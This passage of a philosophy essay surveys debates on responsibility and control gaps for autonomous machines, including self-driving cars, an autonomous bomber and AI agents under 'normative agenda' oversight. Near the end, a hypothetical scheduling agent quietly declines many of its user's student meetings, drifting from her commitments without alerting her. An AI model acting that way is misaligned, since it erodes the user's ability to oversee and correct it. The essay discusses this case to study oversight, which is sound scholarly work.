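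Social control changes the circumstances in which the agent operates. For example, a rule may require drones to keep their distance from built-up areas. In Britain, a self-driving vehicle's authorisation must specify the places and circumstances in which it can drive itself safely and legally. A car can thus have a control gap in one place and not in another. If Waymo's cars turned out not to be cautious enough around schools, the company could close the gap by improving the software. A regulator could also close it without changing the cars, by keeping them away from schools at drop-off time.

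The strictest form of social control is a ban. The duty Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose would rule out a particular weapon, such as Sparrow's aircraft, if nobody could reduce its risk to an acceptable level. They do not think, however, that the risks of autonomous machines are bound to be too high.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that regulators set the standards, often with manufacturers taking part in the testing, but the paper doesn't explain how to decide which risks are acceptable. In Britain, the transport secretary drafts a statement of safety principles and must consult organisations representing business, road users and road safety. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement.

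In a consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked whether self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or simply safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The Department for Transport kept that standard in its 2026 draft, arguing that a higher one would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer. The industry body ITS UK welcomed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

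A vote in Parliament gives democratic backing to a standard, but it doesn't prove that the risk the standard allows is morally acceptable. Regulators can also fail in the duty of moral control, for instance by setting the standard too low. They couldn't fail in this way if their decision alone determined what level of risk is acceptable.

It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose a new fleet halves the number of injuries to people in cars but injures slightly more pedestrians. Total injuries fall, but pedestrians are worse off and never agreed to the added risk. To address such cases, the department's draft states that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept the same restriction, but they would then need to explain what makes a distribution of risk fair, as well as how much risk is too much.

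## What critics say the control gap leaves out

A car can have all the control it should have and still hit a child. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the collision an accident, with nobody to blame and no control gap to close. Since 2024, several philosophers have argued that something is still missing in such cases, usually for the victims. Some were writing about responsibility gaps in general, but their arguments also bear on the control gap.

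### Victims

Suppose a man shoves a woman on a railway platform. Her anger fades when she realises that he is having a seizure, but she would stay angry if she found out that he had done it for a bet. Philosophers call responses like anger, resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), Rebera argues that we make sense of a harm partly by keeping or dropping these attitudes as we learn more about the other person's motives and character.

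A machine can disrupt this process. Parents whose child has been in a collision with a driverless car may resent the car, then feel foolish for resenting it, and the car still has no motive or character for them to learn about. Rebera thinks such victims can suffer what he calls hermeneutic harm on top of the injury. A later paper, *Hidden risks*, explains that this harm occurs when people cannot make sense of, or come to terms with, what has happened to them. It resembles the trauma that can follow a mugging. It doesn't depend on flawed design or misuse, so a machine without a control gap could cause it.

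Rebera says that hermeneutic harm can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real, so he isn't trying to refute Hindriks and Veluwenkamp. They could reply that, on their view, the parents should ask whether the collision was an accident or somebody's fault. But the parents might learn that it was an accident and still be unable to come to terms with it. The same is true of parents whose child dies in a storm, so Rebera needs a reason to think that machines are different. The most plausible reason is that a car, unlike a storm, behaves enough like a driver to provoke resentment, even though it isn't the kind of thing that can deserve it.

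### Vulnerability

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that philosophers have looked for the gap in the wrong place. They call Matthias's two conditions for blame, control and foresight, "a red herring", because people often lack control and self-knowledge too. They cite experiments in which cues people did not consciously notice changed how they voted or how much they donated, but acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable and important such results are. People also sincerely give mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. If these shortcomings removed responsibility, we could hardly hold anyone responsible for anything.

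Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible is justified by its effects. When we blame people or ask them to explain themselves, we help them become more responsible, but only if they are vulnerable to what we say and feel about them. A driver who has to face the parents of a child she injured is likely to drive differently afterwards.

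Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the real gap is one of vulnerability. Software is not vulnerable to the people it harms. Those who build and run it could be, but modern organisations divide the work among so many people that few have to answer to anyone the system harms. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving car that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. A corporate fine, with no moral blame for anyone in particular, would not satisfy the victims or restore public trust.

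Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have a good answer to the example. A car that would do this has an enormous control gap, and whoever let it onto the road is presumably to blame. If that person is never blamed, the problem is how we assign blame, not that no one is to blame. They can also accept the psychological evidence, since they ask only that a machine's risk be acceptable, which doesn't require perfect control.

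The criticism is stronger as a point about motivation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say enablers have a duty to find and close control gaps, but an engineer who will never meet a victim, and whose company treats fines as a cost of business, has less reason to look for these gaps. Invulnerability may therefore be one cause of control gaps. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept this without changing their definition, but they would then have to say more about how to make enablers do their duty.

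### Answering for an accident

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), also denies that there is a responsibility gap, but because he thinks that too many people are responsible, not too few. This is compatible with the claim that some harms are nobody's fault, because by responsibility Kiener means answerability rather than blame. A person is answerable for something if others can reasonably ask her to give her reasons for it. In his view, she is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He calls this strict answerability because she need not have done anything wrong.

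Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, without negligence. David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of responsibility, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Kiener disagrees. He argues that it would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that their child's death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, the parents are entitled to hear the driver's account of what happened, what precautions he took, and that he meant no harm. If the driver was clearly not at fault, a few words may be enough.

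Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today, but didn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow or, failing that, to apologise. Likewise, the lorry driver met his obligation to guard against hitting anyone but hit someone anyway, and the next best thing he can do is answer for it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

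Now suppose the lorry drives itself. Software engineers wrote the algorithms, a quality team ran the tests, compliance officers checked the system against the rules, and designers decided which alerts users would see. Kiener thinks such cases involve an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people in practice.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can accept nearly all of this. The lorry driver is blameless and answerable, and the engineers of a car that meets the right standard could be too. The duty of moral control even supplies the obligation that Kiener requires. Kiener's view also offers something to the victims Rebera discusses. Parents learn more from an engineer who explains what the car detected and why it braked when it did than from being told only that it was an accident.

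The weaker part of Kiener's view is the requirement that an answerable person caused the harm. The lorry driver was at the wheel, but it is less clear that a tester who ran some simulations two years earlier caused the collision. If any contribution counts as a cause, then the tyre maker also caused it. Kiener can exclude the tyre maker, who had no obligation to guard against software that fails to detect children. But the tester did have that obligation, and Matthias would dispute that she caused the harm, since the machine went on learning after she had finished with it.

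### Whom people hold responsible

Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to find someone to blame and punish when an agent causes harm. If a machine causes the harm and nobody deserves the blame, this desire has no proper target. He called this a retribution gap. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested part of this idea in the United States, Japan and Germany.

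They recruited 398 people online and kept 307, after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey's language. Everyone read a story, based on Sparrow's aircraft, in which a general sends a plane to attack a metal factory but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. They randomly told participants that the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and how morally responsible the pilot and the general each were.

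The table gives the differences in moral responsibility as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI than for sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

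People held the AI responsible, though less so than the human pilot. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. People also held the general more responsible when the AI was the pilot, which offset some of the difference. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions of the story, though a study of this size could miss a small one. They also found no significant difference in how wrong people thought the bombing was.

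Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with a machine. But in their data, people held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot. They still held him less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb, so he did not take on all of the pilot's responsibility.

The study supports Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to hold responsible, but the participants rated moral responsibility and did not say whether anyone should be punished. They also read about a war crime, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to accidents.

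Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have good reason to deny that such results could show that blame is fitting. Many participants held the machine morally responsible, which almost all philosophers in the debate think is a mistake for present-day machines. If participants' judgments about the machine are unreliable, we can't simply trust their judgments when they suggest that someone must be to blame. The ratings of the general don't refute Sparrow either. As Kneer and Christen describe the story, it leaves open whether the general took reasonable care, so participants may have thought it reckless to send the AI at all.

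Kraaijeveld makes a related argument in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020). He thinks our urge to punish cannot justify punishing anyone for what a robot did if nobody is a suitable target for blame. He compares the urge to an unconscious bias and says we should take responsibility for it and plan ahead so that we don't act on it.

People's judgments are still good evidence of what they will do. Kneer and Christen warn that manufacturers or commanders could exploit the readiness to blame machines to avoid blame themselves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that this would be easiest when the AI chooses the means. Participants in its experiments saw a person who set both the goal and the means as the main cause of the harm, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose the means, or both the goal and the means. Causing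 a harm is different from being to blame for it, but the pattern is worrying for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp. The more a machine decides for itself, the more any blame for its actions must fall on people in the background, whom others may overlook.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon trace some of the disagreement to an older dispute about which comes first, being responsible or being held responsible. On one view, facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, make her responsible, and we are right to hold her responsible only if those facts hold. The other view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), is that our practices of resenting, thanking and forgiving one another make people responsible.

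An obvious problem with Strawson's view is that small children would not become responsible just because most people started blaming them. Defenders of the view usually reply that a response such as blame must also be fitting. By the same reasoning, the ratings in the three-country study would not on their own make EMEX2 a responsible agent.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp put being responsible before being held responsible, since they derive blame from control, knowledge and the capacity to respond to moral reasons. Vallor and Vierkant follow Strawson in starting from the practice of holding people responsible. This helps to explain why the two pairs disagree about the homeless camp. If being responsible comes first, an engineer can be fully to blame even if no victim ever finds her, but if the practice comes first, blame that never reaches anyone has not served the purpose that justifies it.

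The distinction between putting being responsible first and putting the practice of holding people responsible first doesn't explain every disagreement about responsibility gaps. Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow among those who put being responsible first, yet he believes in these gaps and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do not. Oimann and Tollon also say they found nobody who puts the practice first and still believes in gaps. Vallor and Vierkant seem to hold both views, although the gap they describe is a lack of vulnerability. Oimann and Tollon classify philosophers by whether they use words like "control" and "autonomy", which is risky because followers of Strawson can use those words too.

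### Two concepts instead of one

In 2024, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks called the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. A year later, writing alone, Veluwenkamp compared the definitions of the idea that philosophers have given for machines and for organisations. He reached the milder verdict that the concept is defective, and proposed replacing it with two more precise ones.

An epistemic responsibility gap, in which it is hard to identify who is to blame, needs a different remedy from a control misalignment, in which control is in the wrong place. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pensioner, and its manufacturer has kept no record of who approved the latest software. Better records would help investigators find the person at fault, but would not make the robot any safer. A new braking system might make the robot much safer without improving the records.

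Control misalignment also seems broader than the control gap. A control gap is a shortfall in one agent's control, whereas Veluwenkamp wants the concept of control misalignment to help ensure "the right distribution of control". It could therefore cover cases where the wrong person has control. For instance, a remote worker who lacks a clear view of the road might be able to overrule a driverless taxi, while a passenger who can see a cyclist cannot stop the taxi.

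The 2025 proposal is easier to defend than the incoherence argument because it doesn't rely on the disputed principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. Even a coherent concept can be worth replacing if it groups together problems that need different solutions.

Sparrow would probably say that neither concept captures his worry. If the army's records were complete and showed that nobody was at fault for the bombing, there would be no epistemic gap. If Veluwenkamp said that the aircraft should never have had so much control, Sparrow would agree, but he would add that the killings call for blame and that there is nobody to bear it. Sparrow can't express this claim with Veluwenkamp's new concepts, and that is an advantage of the concepts only if Sparrow's claim is wrong.

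### AI agents

In 2026 the discussion turned to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as arranging a trip, with little supervision. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage", arguing that such systems cannot be accountable at all, so responsibility is concentrated in the people who design, deploy and operate them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would accept the conclusion that there is no gap, but the argument doesn't establish this if responsibility means blame, because a machine's inability to bear blame doesn't show that there is any blame for people to bear.

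*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which is about groups of people and AI agents working together, describes a debate between fatalists, who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp fit neither description well, since they deny that this gap exists but think autonomous machines create a different danger. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), about AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, cites the 2024 paper only in a footnote.

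Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make much more use of these ideas. They think the main task with AI agents is to close a control gap by making the risk acceptable, not to find someone to blame. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she checks only the overall pattern from time to time, she may notice a problem too late. Over a week, the agent might decline many meetings, each for a good reason, and most of them with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising her students and would be dismayed, but no single refusal would have alerted her.

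Baum and colleagues propose that an agent's user control it in advance by writing a "normative agenda". The agenda states what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to the user. The user then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. This is a version of meaningful human control, because the agent is supposed to respond to the user's long-term plans and commitments as well as immediate instructions.

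Baum and colleagues combine this with strict answerability. If the agent causes harm, the research leader must answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They also distinguish several ways things can go wrong. She may have written a poor agenda, the system may have translated it badly or failed to comply with it, or she may have inspected the results carelessly. Knowing which failure occurred helps show where to look for responsibility, which should make epistemic responsibility gaps less common.

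The research leader is partly an enabler and partly an operator. She sets the conditions under which the agent acts, but she also takes over when it hands a decision back. The proposal depends heavily on her judgment. If she didn't care about her students, the agent could follow her agenda perfectly and still treat them badly. Baum and colleagues therefore want other people, including those the agent affects, to be able to challenge the agenda. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would have to insist on something like this, because they measure a control gap by the risk to others, and an agent that does exactly what its user wants can still put others at too much risk.
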